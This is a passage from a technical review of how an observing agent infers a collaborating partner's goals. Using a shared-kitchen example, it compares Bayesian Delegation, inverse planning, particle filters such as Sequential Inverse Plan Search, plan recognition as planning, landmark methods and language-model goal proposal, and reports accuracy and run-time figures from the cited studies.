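| No sharing | 71.57 | 67.21 | 62.49 | 0.556 |
| Greedy | 71.11 | 75.87 | 63.40 | 0.172 |

In the first two columns, every cook in the kitchen uses the same version. With two cooks, replacing the informed prior with a uniform one adds 15.1 steps, and switching off the updates adds 2.3. If the runs are independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 2.5 and 2.1, so the benefit of the prior is clear, but the benefit of updating could be due to chance. The whole method and the uniform version rule out the same impossible sub-tasks, so the 15-step difference comes entirely from the informed prior's preference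 for quick allocations.

Apart from its accuracy, that preference probably helps in self-play because both cooks see the same kitchen and compute nearly the same prior, so they tend to settle on the same allocation without communicating. One informed cook seems to be enough, because a pair with one cook using the whole method and the other using the uniform version took 36.6 steps. The same gain is unlikely with a partner who chooses sub-tasks by some other rule, such as always doing the lettuce first.

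Updating mattered more in larger teams. With three cooks, the fixed version took 6.8 more steps than the whole method, more than twice the standard error of about 2.8. The whole method was about as fast with three cooks as with two, while the fixed and uniform versions slowed down.

Wang and colleagues also argue that updating is important for recipes that the cooks can complete in several orders. Once the lettuce and tomato are chopped, the cooks can combine them first or plate either one first. In the divided kitchen, neither cook can finish alone, so they have to settle on the same order. The full method took 30.9 steps there, compared with 35.8 for the fixed version and 50.5 for the uniform one. Cooks that never updated often got stuck when one held a plate and the other held lettuce, and neither put its object down for the other to pick up.

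The step counts only partly support this argument. In the kitchen with the narrow gap, the whole method finished the salad in 48.6 steps and the fixed version in 57.8. In the open kitchen, the fixed version was slightly faster, taking 50.1 steps while the whole method took 53.8. The standard errors in both kitchens were around seven or eight steps.

The harm from ruling out shared sub-tasks depends on the kitchen, which the no-sharing version's average doesn't show. In the open kitchen, this version delivered the tomato in 24.7 steps, slightly faster than the full method's 25.6. In the divided kitchen, it almost always reached the 100-step limit, because the cooks had to share sub-tasks and the prior gave sharing zero probability.

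The averages for unfamiliar partners are hard to compare because each version faced a different set of partners. The three better versions all faced the no-sharing and greedy partners. The whole method took 59.1 steps with the no-sharing partner and 58.9 with the greedy one, the uniform version took 59.9 and 60.7, and the fixed version took 60.4 and 63.3. Both partners did much better with these versions than when paired with their own kind, but the quality of the observer's inference made little difference. All the partners used the same list of sub-tasks and the same kind of planner, so working with a person would be a harder test.

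People took part only as judges. In the final experiment, 45 participants watched six short scenes and rated how likely each cook was to be doing each sub-task, alone or jointly. Removing either the informed prior or the updating lowered the model's correlation with these ratings by about 0.09. Wang and colleagues had fitted β to the same ratings, which gave a value of 1.3.

### The price of a strong prior

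A strong prior saves time when it is right and delays the observer when it is wrong. The corridor example shows by how much. At β = 1, each step to the left is about 7.4 times as probable if the partner wants the tomato, and the odds are multiplied by this ratio at every step. With natural logarithms, the multiplication becomes addition:

log odds after n left steps = log prior odds + 2βn

The 2 is the difference in path length between a good step and a bad one. If the prior is 99 to 1 against the tomato, the log odds start at −4.6 and rise by 2 with each step. They reach −0.6 after two steps and 1.4 after three, which is a probability of 0.80 for the tomato.

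| Prior odds against the true intention | Steps to overturn it at β = 1 | Steps to overturn it at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 99 to 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 999 to 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 999,999 to 1 | 7 | 14 |
| Prior of zero | never | never |

Even a very strong prior against the partner's true intention delays the observer by only a few steps, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the odds. But that is long when the partner reaches the tomato in four steps. With a 99 to 1 prior, the observer infers the right intention only one step before the partner arrives at β = 1, and is still wrong when the partner arrives at β = 0.5. In a real kitchen the delay would usually be longer, since many steps fit several intentions equally well.

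A prior of zero is therefore safe only for intentions that really are impossible. Even the precondition rule in Bayesian Delegation can exclude a real intention. For example, a person might fetch a plate while the partner is still chopping the lettuce, to have it ready. The algorithm gives plating a probability of zero at that point, so it can only treat the walk to the plates as an odd way of chopping something. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their cooks can't look ahead to sub-tasks that are not yet possible.

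A poor prior can also reduce an observer's payoff long after the observer has identified the correct model of its partner. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, compared ten ways of setting the prior in 78 simple two-player games, each repeated for 100 or 10,000 rounds. The observer had ten candidate models of the other player, always including the correct one. It often identified the correct model within three to five rounds, but the choice of prior still affected its average payoff over the long run.

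Albrecht and colleagues explain that the prior determines the observer's first actions, and the other player adapts to them. Some simulated players cooperated until the observer deviated from an expected sequence, then played defensively for the rest of the game. In a kitchen, an observer that starts by taking every tomato may teach its partner to leave the tomatoes alone. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect of the prior and sometimes increased it.

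The same study found that a program can set the prior automatically, for instance by favouring models of the partner that would lead to high payoffs. Priors computed by linear programming had to give every model a probability above zero, so that the observer would not rule any out prematurely.

### Goal spaces too large to list

Wang and colleagues could take a complete list of sub-tasks from the recipe, but a stranger in a household kitchen could be making any of thousands of dishes. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) propose that people use cues in the scene to come up with a few candidate goals, then check those with inverse planning. For example, an observer who sees that someone has just boiled a kettle can think of tea as a possible goal without going through every possible drink.

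They tested the idea with a game called Block Words, in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and the observer has to guess it. The blocks in each round could spell between 145 and 807 English words. The algorithm keeps a small number of candidates, N, and revises them after every action:

1. It finds a partial word in the stacks, usually the one the agent has just added to, and uses statistics on letter sequences to propose N complete words.
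2. It works out how well each new word explains all the actions so far, multiplies this by the word's prior probability, and divides by the probability of proposing that word.
3. It updates the weights of the older candidates using the latest action.
4. It draws N candidates at random in proportion to their weights and merges any duplicates.

Dividing in the second step keeps a word from gaining an advantage just because the letters bring it to mind easily. Methods that maintain a weighted set of samples this way are called particle filters.

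Suppose the agent has stacked i, n and k, so that "pink" seems likely, and then puts the t on top of the p. The letters still suggest "pink", but someone spelling it would be unlikely to cover the one block they still needed. Inverse planning therefore gives that move a low probability under "pink", so "pink" is no longer a likely goal.

| Method | Seconds per action | Average probability of the true word | Standard deviation between runs |
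|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference over all words | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Proposals and planning, N = 2 | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Proposals and planning, N = 20 | 0.44 | 0.173 | 0.069 |
| Proposals only, N = 2 | 0.0004 | 0.145 | 0.171 |

On a laptop, the combined method with two candidates was about 90 times as fast as exact inference and slightly more accurate on average. An approximation can be more accurate than exact inference because exact inference is exact only for the assumed prior and planner. With few samples, the correction for easily proposed words is imperfect, and in these scenarios those words were probably right more often than the prior implied.

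The average also doesn't show how much runs with two candidates vary. An observer in a kitchen gets only one run, so using 20 candidates is safer, and it still stays within a half-second limit. Adding candidates barely improved average accuracy. A more thorough search by the planner raised average accuracy from 0.173 to 0.204 at N = 20, but took 2.14 seconds per action.

The proposals also have to be good, because inverse planning can reject bad ones but can't generate replacements. When the algorithm completed a randomly chosen stack instead of starting with the latest one, its accuracy with two candidates fell from 0.153 to 0.115.

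Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also had 100 people each play eight of the 16 scenarios. They measured how much the models' distributions of guesses overlapped with people's, on a scale where 1 means identical. The combined method scored up to 0.35, exact inference 0.31, and proposals alone 0.30 to 0.32. Two halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other. The differences between the models are small, and the researchers had tuned the parameters to match people. They also excluded 139 of the 800 responses because the participants had added guesses without ever removing any, which may make people look better at discarding hypotheses than they are.

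The method's main weakness appeared in a scenario where the word was "chump". The early moves suggested "jump" and "hump", and most people did not think of "chump" until the final step. The algorithm with two candidates did not propose it until then either. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability two steps earlier because its list of possible words included it from the start. The algorithm proposes new words after every action, so it can still find a missing goal later, but perhaps too late to be useful.

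### Using language models to propose goals

Letter statistics work for spelling, and later systems use language models to suggest goals in less restricted settings. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) describes GOOD, a system that adds and removes candidate goals during a conversation and maintains a probability for each. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025), a language model typically generates three to five possible intentions for the partner from a description of the situation, with starting probabilities that Bayes' rule then updates.

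*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a system that infers a person's goal from both speech and actions. After a vague request such as "something sweet and healthy", a language model revises the list of candidate dishes each time the person acts. A language model also scores how well each dish fits, which replaces the inverse planning step of computing the partner's plan for every goal.

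Ghose and colleagues tested BALI in 967 simulated cooking sessions covering 30 recipes. Without a list of the recipes, BALI named the right dish 57.5% of the time and caused 4.9 unnecessary steps per session. GOOD named the right dish almost as often (56.7%) but caused 13.4 unnecessary steps. A version that used only actions named the right dish 49.8% of the time and caused 11.8 unnecessary steps. That version is the more relevant comparison for an observer that can't talk to its partner. With the complete list of 30 recipes, BALI caused only 1.9 unnecessary steps, so a complete list is still useful when a designer can provide one.

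If the partner can answer questions, the observer can also reduce its uncertainty by asking. In BALI, the robot measures its uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one goal is certain and reaches its maximum, log n, when all n goals are equally probable. The robot asks a question when the entropy exceeds a threshold, set as a fraction of that maximum. The threshold is high just after a question and falls over time, so that the robot doesn't keep interrupting. In the corridor, the entropy is at its maximum before the partner moves, then falls to 53% of the maximum after one step and about 13% after two. With a threshold of 60%, the observer would ask only before the first step.

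With an average of about two questions per session, BALI's accuracy rose to between 75% and 79%, depending on the language model. However, the simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds, and only three trials used a real robot. In those trials, BALI took 12 to 14 seconds per step, which is far too slow for a partner who is already moving.

### Noticing that the true goal is missing

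An observer using Bayes' rule gets no direct warning when the partner's true goal is missing from the list of candidates. The probabilities of the listed goals always add up to one, so one of them may look nearly certain even if all of them are wrong. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, point out that these probabilities show how the candidate models compare with each other, not whether any of them is correct.

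Most systems still depend on a fixed list of candidate goals. *GRAIL* (2026), which learns a policy for each candidate goal by imitation, calls this the standard formulation and leaves unknown goals to future work. Methods differ in how badly they fail when the list is incomplete. *WoRD* (2026) presents a method for recognising where a moving agent is heading. Its estimates became more uncertain when the true destination was not on the list, while a competing method, OWR, assigned high confidence to a wrong destination.

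An observer can detect the problem by inferring the rationality parameter β along with the goal. If every listed goal makes the partner look erratic, the true goal may be missing. Suppose the partner in the corridor is waiting for the knife and paces left, right, left, right. Each pair of steps cancels out, so an observer with β fixed at 1 returns to even odds on the tomato and the lettuce. Yet these four steps have a probability of only 0.011 under either intention, compared with 0.0625 if the partner moves at random (β = 0).

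An observer that started with a probability of 0.1 for β = 0 would raise it to 0.39 after those four steps and to 0.60 after six. If the partner had walked straight to the tomato instead, the probability of β = 0 would have fallen to 0.02. The check needs very little extra computation because different values of β can share the same plans.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to a robot arm that learns from being pushed. In one example, a person pushes the arm to keep a coffee cup upright, but the robot can only represent a preference about the cup's distance from the table. With β fixed, the robot interprets the pushes as a preference about distance, and its movements start to oscillate. When it estimates β instead, it finds that the pushes are an inefficient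 way to change the distance and infers that its model probably doesn't explain them. It then changes its estimate of the person's preference very little, though it still doesn't learn to keep the cup upright.

A robot that shares a room with a walking person can benefit in the same way. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), a person walked to two destinations on the robot's list of possible goals and then back to the start, which was not on the list. The robot that inferred β kept about the same minimum distance from the person as robots with a fixed β, and finished several seconds sooner.

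But a low β could also mean that the partner is pursuing an ordinary goal clumsily. A high β doesn't prove that the list is complete, either. A partner heading for a plate just beyond the lettuce takes the same steps as one who wants the lettuce, so the observer would grow more confident in the wrong answer until the partner walked past the lettuce. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect it to be worse with larger sets of hypotheses, where one is more likely to fit by accident.

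Albrecht and Ramamoorthy instead use a significance test. At each step, the observer samples actions from its model of the partner and scores how well they fit the model's predictions. It then scores the partner's real actions the same way. If the real score is very unusual among the simulated scores, the observer rejects the model. One cycle took less than 10 milliseconds on average, even with 20 possible actions.

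With partners that chose from randomly generated probabilities, the best versions of the test were right nearly all the time. But that accuracy is an average over 10,000 steps, so we can't infer much from it about the first 30 steps of making a salad. The test was also much less reliable at rejecting wrong models of partners that adapt to the observer, because the observer's actions often didn't expose the differences between the model and the partner. For example, if a partner gives way only when someone blocks its path, an observer that never blocks it can't find out whether its model predicts this correctly. Detection improved when the observer acted at random, but random actions would waste time when cooking.

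An observer that rejects all its hypotheses can fall back on an action that is useful whatever the partner wants, or look for new candidate goals in the scene. It has to judge each new goal against everything the partner has done so far, as the Block Words algorithm does, which takes longer the later the goal is added. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may save effort by generating new hypotheses only at certain moments and by forgetting older observations. An observer with little time could do the same, but it might forget an early action that would have ruled out the new goal.

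## Limiting the planning done for each hypothesis

Even a short list of goals can take too long to check if the observer needs a complete plan for each one. In the kitchen with six million states, value iteration mostly computes values for states the partner will never visit. An observer can avoid much of this computation by planning only from the states the partner reaches. It can reduce the computation further by assuming that the partner doesn't plan all the way to its goal.

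### Comparing the costs of plans

*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) showed how to infer goals with an ordinary planner, which looks for a single sequence of actions leading from the starting state to a goal. For each candidate goal, the observer computes the cost of the best plan and the cost of the best plan that includes the observed actions. The observer keeps the goal if the two costs are equal and rules it out if including the observed actions raises the cost.

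In one of their examples, an agent takes apart a stack of six lettered blocks to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray" from top to bottom. It takes the T off the stack, later removes the R, and then picks the T up again from the table. The agent has a reason to pick the T up again only if it is spelling "tray", because "year" has no T and "yeast" has its T at the bottom, so the block could have stayed on the table.

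This rule excludes the true goal as soon as the partner wastes a step. In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced it with a probability:

P(O | g) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

Here O is the sequence of observed actions, and Δ is the cost of the best plan for g that includes O minus the cost of the best plan for g that doesn't. The formula follows from giving each of these two plans a probability proportional to exp(−β × cost).

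Suppose a cook can step forward, back, left or right, and a plate is four steps straight ahead. The tomato is four steps ahead and two to the left, and the lettuce is four ahead and two to the right. The cook steps forward. With β at 1 and equal priors, the calculation is:

| Goal | Best cost with this step | Best cost without it | Δ | Likelihood | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
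| Plate | 4 | 6 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Tomato | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Lettuce | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

The 2009 rule would keep all three goals without ranking them. The 2010 formula favours the plate, because a cook who wanted the tomato could just as well have started by stepping left.

The formula also allows for detours. In another of their examples, an agent wanders across an open grid, and after six moves Δ is 3.17 for goal A and 0.83 for goal C. The earlier rule would have excluded both goals. With β at 1, the formula gives them likelihoods of 0.04 and 0.30, so C is about 7.5 times as probable as A.

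Using only the shortest plan on each side is an approximation. The cook has 15 shortest routes to the tomato, and 10 of them begin with a step forward. A cook who chose among them at random would step forward with probability 0.67, but the formula gives 0.50 because it doesn't count the routes.

The method needs two plans for every goal, so its speed depends on the planner. Ramírez and Geffner compared an optimal planner with a greedy one that stops at the first plan it finds. In one test, the method had to infer from half of a person's actions whether they were making breakfast, lunch or dinner. It took 219 seconds per problem with the optimal planner and 0.7 seconds with the greedy one, and the true goal was always among the most probable with either planner. In another test, it had to infer which of 20 words an agent was spelling with blocks. The greedy planner reduced the time from 1,423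 seconds to 53, but the true word was among the most probable in only 54% of the problems, compared with 100% for the optimal planner. The greedy planner's plans are sometimes longer than necessary, and an error of a step or two can change the ranking of the goals.

The 2009 paper also tested a version that does no search. It builds a relaxed plan, which ignores that actions can undo earlier results, so a cook who picks up a plate still counts as having free hands. With half the actions observed, this version took a third of a second on the block problems, while the exact method took over 20 minutes. The goals it kept overlapped with the exact method's by 84% on these problems and by 91% to 100% in the other three domains.

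### Reusing plans and counting landmarks

These times are for a single set of observations. When actions arrive one at a time, the observer must compute both plans for every goal after each action, which takes 240 planner calls for six goals and 20 actions.

*Heuristic Online Goal Recognition in Continuous Domains* (Vered and Kaminka, 2017) reduces the number of planner calls by computing an ideal plan from the starting point only once for each goal. After each action, the planner only finds the best continuation from the partner's current position to each goal. A goal's score is the cost of its ideal plan divided by the combined cost of the partner's path so far and the best continuation. With six goals and 20 actions, this method requires 126 planner calls.

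In the corridor, one step to the left gives the tomato a score of 4/4 and the lettuce 4/6. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.60 and 0.40, whereas the soft-max rule gave 0.88 and 0.12. The scores rank the goals correctly, but an observer should be careful about using them as probabilities when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

Vered and Kaminka add two shortcuts. The observer keeps its old plans as long as the partner stays closer to the leading goal's plan than to any other. It also permanently drops a goal when the partner's movement points too far away from the planned route (more than 120 degrees in their navigation tests). If the partner never strays from the predicted routes, the six initial calls are enough. But a partner may choose a different route that is just as short. And if a cook steps back to let someone pass, the observer could permanently drop the right goal.

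An observer can also avoid planning during the task by using landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan has to make true at some point. A salad needs chopped lettuce, for example, whatever order the cook works in. The observer counts how many of each goal's landmarks the partner has achieved. Pereira and Meneguzzi (2016), in *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition*, reported that this was ten times as fast as the best existing method and more accurate. They also used landmarks to shorten the list of goals before running a planner. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019), in *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, again found large time savings, with accuracy that matched and often exceeded that of other methods. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) still describes landmark counting as efficient.

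Landmarks are better at identifying a dish than at predicting the partner's next step. On an open floor, a cook can reach the tomato by many routes, so no square along the way is a landmark and the landmark count doesn't change until the cook arrives. The starting position is technically a landmark, but Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues found in *Planning Landmark Based Goal Recognition Revisited* (2023) that leaving out facts that are already true at the start improves recognition.

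Wilken, Cohausz and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Probability Vector Based Goal Recognition*, use every fact instead of only the unavoidable ones. For each goal, they estimate how likely each fact is to become true on the way to that goal. If the partner has two equally good routes to the tomato, the probability that they step on a square that lies on only one route is 0.5. A goal's score rises when the partner makes expected facts true and falls when the partner does something that no plan for that goal would include. In their tests, the method was more precise than existing ones, especially when the observer missed many of the actions, and it took less computation.

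### A partner that plans only part of the way

Comparing plan costs works best when the partner has a good complete plan. A real cook may set off towards the knife without having thought about where the lettuce is. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model this limited planning in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. Their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, assumes that the partner searches for a plan for a limited time and then follows the resulting partial plan. The partner searches again only when the plan runs out or leads to an unexpected state.

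The partner's search is a noisy version of A*, a standard planning algorithm that tries the most promising states first. It rates a state s by f(s), the cost of reaching s plus an estimate of the remaining cost. The estimate can be crude, such as the distance to the goal ignoring locked doors. The probability that the partner explores s next is:

P(s) ∝ exp(−f(s)/γ)

The parameter γ sets how erratic the search is. At the usual setting of 0.1, a state whose estimated cost is one step higher than another's is about 22,000 times less likely to be explored next. The modelled partner therefore mostly follows its estimate, and its mistakes come largely from relying on that estimate and stopping too soon. The number of states it explores varies randomly around an average of 38, and very short or very long searches are rare.

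### One update of the algorithm

Sequential Inverse Plan Search is a particle filter. Each of its weighted samples, called particles, contains a goal, a partial plan for reaching it, and the state that the plan predicts. When a new observation arrives, the observer:

1. checks whether a few particles hold most of the weight. If so, it draws a new set at random in proportion to the weights, which copies good particles and removes poor ones. This is called resampling.
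2. works out the state that each particle's last planned action would have produced.
3. looks up the next action in each particle's plan. If the plan has run out, it draws a search budget at random and runs the noisy search to extend the plan.
4. multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation, given the state that the particle predicts.
5. adds up the weights of the particles for each goal and divides by the total, which gives the probability of that goal.

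To decide whether to resample, the observer can calculate the effective number of particles, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, once the weights are scaled to add up to one. If one of 20 particles has a weight of 0.9 and the other 19 share the rest, the effective number is about 1.2. This is below the threshold used in the experiments, a quarter of the number of particles (here 5), so the observer would resample.

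The third step saves most of the computation. If partial plans last six steps on average, about five of the 30 particles need a new search at each step, and the others use the next action in their existing plans.

The fourth step allows for small errors in the observer's view of the world. For positions, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a normal distribution with a standard deviation of a quarter of a square. A particle that predicts the partner one square away from its true position is therefore weighted down by a factor of about 3,000 relative to a correct one. In the corridor example, a step in the wrong direction changed the odds by a factor of only 7.4. Sequential Inverse Plan Search can therefore produce confident inferences after very few actions, but it can also discard a nearly correct plan just as quickly.

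To recover from such errors, the algorithm can add a rejuvenation step after resampling. This step proposes either replacing a particle's goal with one near the partner's current position, or redoing the particle's plan from around the point where the plan stopped matching the partner's actions. The algorithm then uses an acceptance rule to keep or reject the change, so that the new particles still represent the correct probabilities.

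### Accuracy and running time

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the algorithm in four domains. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger across a small grid. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent must reach one of three gems in a maze where each key opens one door and can't be used again. In Block Words, the task is to spell one of five words. Intrusion Detection has 20 possible sets of attacks on computer servers and about 10^30 states.

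They compared it with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses value iteration to compute a policy for each goal in advance and then applies the soft-max rule. They also compared it with a version of plan recognition as planning that finds a new best plan for every goal after each action. The agents in these tests planned imperfectly. The table shows how often the true goal ranked first after three-quarters of the actions, and the average time per action, including preparation.

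| Domain | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | Plan recognition as planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3 goals) | 67%, 2.3 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 100%, 7.7 s |
| Doors, Keys & Gems (3 goals) | 70%, 0.9 s | 33%, 133 s | 83%, 3.1 s |
| Block Words (5 goals) | 97%, 4.4 s | 53%, 61 s | 100%, 39 s |
| Intrusion Detection (20 goals) | 80%, 27 s | 5%, 1,040 s | 100%, 330 s |

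Inverse reinforcement learning is the best choice for Taxi, which has only 125 states. In the maze and in Intrusion Detection, it did no better than chance because value iteration couldn't cover enough states. A second version concentrated on the states the agents were going to visit and ranked the true goal first in 75% to 100% of cases. No observer could use that version in practice, because it requires the partner's path in advance.

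Plan recognition as planning most often ranked the true goal first, but it sometimes gave that goal only a low probability. Halfway through the Taxi journeys, it ranked the true goal first every time but gave it an average probability of only 0.35, barely more than an even split among the possible goals. Halfway through Block Words, Sequential Inverse Plan Search gave the true word an average probability of 0.89, compared with 0.77 for plan recognition as planning.

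The averages include preparation, which a designer might be able to do in advance. Excluding preparation, Sequential Inverse Plan Search took 0.7 seconds per action in the maze and 3.9 in Intrusion Detection, compared with 3.0 and 332 for plan recognition as planning. It is much faster, but even 0.7 seconds exceeds the half-second limit from the earlier examples. Inverse reinforcement learning ran in a different programming language on a different computer, so small differences between its times and those of the other methods don't mean much.

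### Why a limited planner can be more accurate

Suppose a cook who wants to chop lettuce walks five steps to the knife, realizes there is nothing to chop, and goes back for the lettuce. If each of the five steps was in the wrong direction, the soft-max rule with β at 1 gives each one a probability of 0.12, as in the corridor, and all five together a probability of about 1 in 40,000. But the cook made only one mistake, which was to start walking before working out the whole plan. If cooks do that one time in ten, the entire detour has a probability of about 0.1. An observer that models the planning can therefore keep the right goal among its hypotheses, while one that treats each step as a separate mistake will probably drop it.

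The methods differ most when an agent makes an irreversible mistake. In one of the mazes, an agent uses its only key on the first of two doors in front of the blue gem and gets stuck. Sequential Inverse Plan Search still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem, because a short search guided by distance would lead it to that door. Plan recognition as planning assumes that the agent can still reach every goal, so it returns to equal probabilities for all three gems once the agent is stuck.

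In a small pilot study, people also judged the gem agents' goals in ten mazes. Their judgments had a correlation of 0.89 with the inferences from Sequential Inverse Plan Search and 0.51 with those from the version of inverse reinforcement learning that was given the paths in advance.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended the model to three kinds of mistake. The agent can still plan badly, but it can also temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one or carry out an action it didn't intend. In their example, someone who leaves home without their keys and turns back after one step probably took that step by accident, while someone who turns back at the bus stop probably forgot to plan for the keys.

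One group of people watched 16 animations of a gem maze, and another watched 16 of Block Words. The analysis used answers from 18 people in the first group and 27 in the second. In one Block Words animation, an agent trying to spell "pear" stacks "paer". People recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were stacked. The standard soft-max model rated "reap" as more likely, because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

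The full model correlated with people's average judgments at 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 in Block Words, higher than the soft-max model or any version with one kind of mistake removed. In the maze, though, models with only action mistakes did slightly better when the agent only took a few false steps. In Block Words, the soft-max model also did well on planning mistakes, probably because the agents corrected them after one or two actions. For a partner whose mistakes are this brief, the simpler soft-max model may be good enough.

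These correlations took a lot of computation. Alanqary and colleagues used 100 particles per goal, averaged ten runs, and chose the parameters that best fitted the same human judgments. An observer in the middle of a task would have only one run and far fewer particles.

### How the particles can go wrong

A particle filter finds the right answer only if at least one particle has both the partner's goal and a plan similar to the partner's. If one search in ten produces the partner's actual plan, ten particles with the right goal will all miss it 35% of the time, and 30 particles will all miss it 4% of the time. Halving the number of particles roughly halves the computation, but it can far more than double the risk of a confident mistake.

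The results for Intrusion Detection suggest that this happened. Halfway through the imperfect attacks, the algorithm gave the true goal an average probability of 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.41. One would expect these figures if it was certain of the right goal in four-fifths of the runs and had ruled it out in the others. The figures were the same after three-quarters of the actions, so the extra evidence apparently didn't help the algorithm recover.

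In these tests, the algorithm used ten particles per goal and no rejuvenation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left rejuvenation out because it is hard to tune and adds planning time, but they say it is necessary for partners that make serious mistakes. The algorithm was designed for such partners, so it is unclear how fast it would be with them. Reserving at least one particle for every goal takes less computation than rejuvenation and prevents resampling from removing a goal entirely, although that particle may still have the wrong plan.

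The assumed planning limits can also be wrong. In Doors, Keys & Gems, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested partners that explored an average of eight states before acting. An observer that assumed the usual 38 ranked the true gem first in 53% of cases, compared with 73% when it assumed the correct limit. In Block Words, some partners judged their progress only by how many parts of the goal were complete. They behaved so erratically that the observer was right just 37% of the time even when it modeled their method correctly.

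The results were more encouraging when five volunteers solved the puzzles. The algorithm ranked their true goal first in 79% of the mazes and 73% of the Block Words problems, although nobody knew how the volunteers planned. An observer could also treat the partner's search budget as uncertain, as it can with β, but this would take extra searches because each budget may lead to a different partial plan.

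### Thinking time as evidence

If a partner plans while it acts, its pauses may reveal something about its goal. A cook that pauses for several seconds before leaving the counter is probably not heading for the plate right in front of it.

*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) tested whether people use this evidence. Participants judged which of two goals a player was pursuing in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through narrow spaces. In some puzzles, one goal was easy, the other was difficult or impossible, and the first moves were consistent with both. When the participants had solved the puzzles themselves earlier, they paused for an average of 2.8 seconds on the way to the easy goal and 7.8 seconds on the way to the hard one.

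Before the player moved, the participants' average confidence in the easy goal was 0.69. It rose to 0.86 if the player moved after a short pause, but only to 0.75 after a long one. The odds of the easy goal were therefore about twice as high after a short pause as after a long one. In other puzzles, where the player's move pointed to one goal or the other, its direction changed the odds by a factor of about 13.

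Timing was even less useful when one goal had two good routes and the other only one. Zhang and colleagues expected a long pause to suggest that the player was choosing between the two routes. But confidence in the goal with one route was almost the same after a short pause (0.58) as after a long one (0.56).

They also compared several models of people's judgments. An observer can include timing by multiplying the likelihood of the action by the likelihood of the pause, which it estimates from how long a planner searches under each goal. Including timing improved the fit for the puzzles with an easy goal but not for the whole set. The choice of planner mattered much more than timing, and a model of a player who plans a little at a time fitted the judgments far better than plan recognition as planning.

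Pauses are therefore most useful when the partner's actions give little evidence of its intentions, such as at the beginning of a task. They are easier to misread when two agents work together. A cook may stop because it is planning a difficult step, or because the observer is in its way.

### Deciding whether to keep watching

An observer can also choose how much evidence to collect. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models this decision with a game in which a player must reach a treasure chest. A coloured barrier may block the way, and only one of several wizards has the amulet that opens it. The player can search alone for the right wizard or watch another character who may already know where to go. The player loses three points for each step moved, five for asking a wizard, and one for each step spent watching.

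The model, called Rational Mentalizing, compares the cost of searching alone with the expected cost of watching:

expected cost of watching = Σ pᵢ (c × Tᵢ + Cᵢ)

Each i is a hypothesis about what the other character wants and believes, and pᵢ is its probability. Tᵢ is the number of steps the player would have to watch before the character's path identified the right wizard or ruled the hypothesis out. c is the cost of watching one step, and Cᵢ is the cost of finishing the task afterwards.

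Suppose searching alone would take 30 points of work. If the character is going for the amulet, watching for four steps would reveal the right wizard and leave 15 points of work, for a total of 19. If it is going somewhere else, the player would find out after two steps and still have 30 points of work, for a total of 32. When the probability that the character is going for the amulet is 0.7, watching has an expected total of 0.7 × 19 + 0.3 × 32 = 22.9, so the player should watch. When the probability is only 0.1, the expected total is 30.7, and the player should start searching. The model repeats this comparison after every step and, if there are several characters, watches the one with the lowest expected total.

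Ying and colleagues compared the model with 298 people across four experiments. Its agreement with how long people watched was 0.89, where 1 means identical numbers. Versions that ignored the other character's goals or didn't weigh the downsides scored 0.21 or less. If there were few wizards and a novice was standing near one, people watched the novice instead of an expert, since the novice's next moves would soon narrow down the options. People also watched somewhat more than the model predicted, perhaps because they were curious or unsure of their inferences.

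This model takes its particle filter from Sequential Inverse Plan Search, but not the limited planner. It assumes a nearly optimal character, gives each combination of goal and belief one particle, and looks up probabilities that the researchers computed beforehand. The results therefore support the rule for deciding when to watch, but they don't show that the inference is fast enough to run during a task.

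The game also pauses for the player, since only the watched character moves during a watching step. In a kitchen, the tomato may be gone by the time the observer finishes watching. A designer who used this rule there would need to increase the penalty for each step to account for such delays, including the observer's own computing time.

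## Replacing the planner with the observer's own next action

An observer that takes part in a task already has a way of choosing its own actions, and it can reuse this to interpret its partner. For each possible intention, it works out what it would do next in the partner's position and checks whether the partner did the same. This requires only one predicted action per intention, whereas inverse planning also requires estimating how good the other actions would have been.

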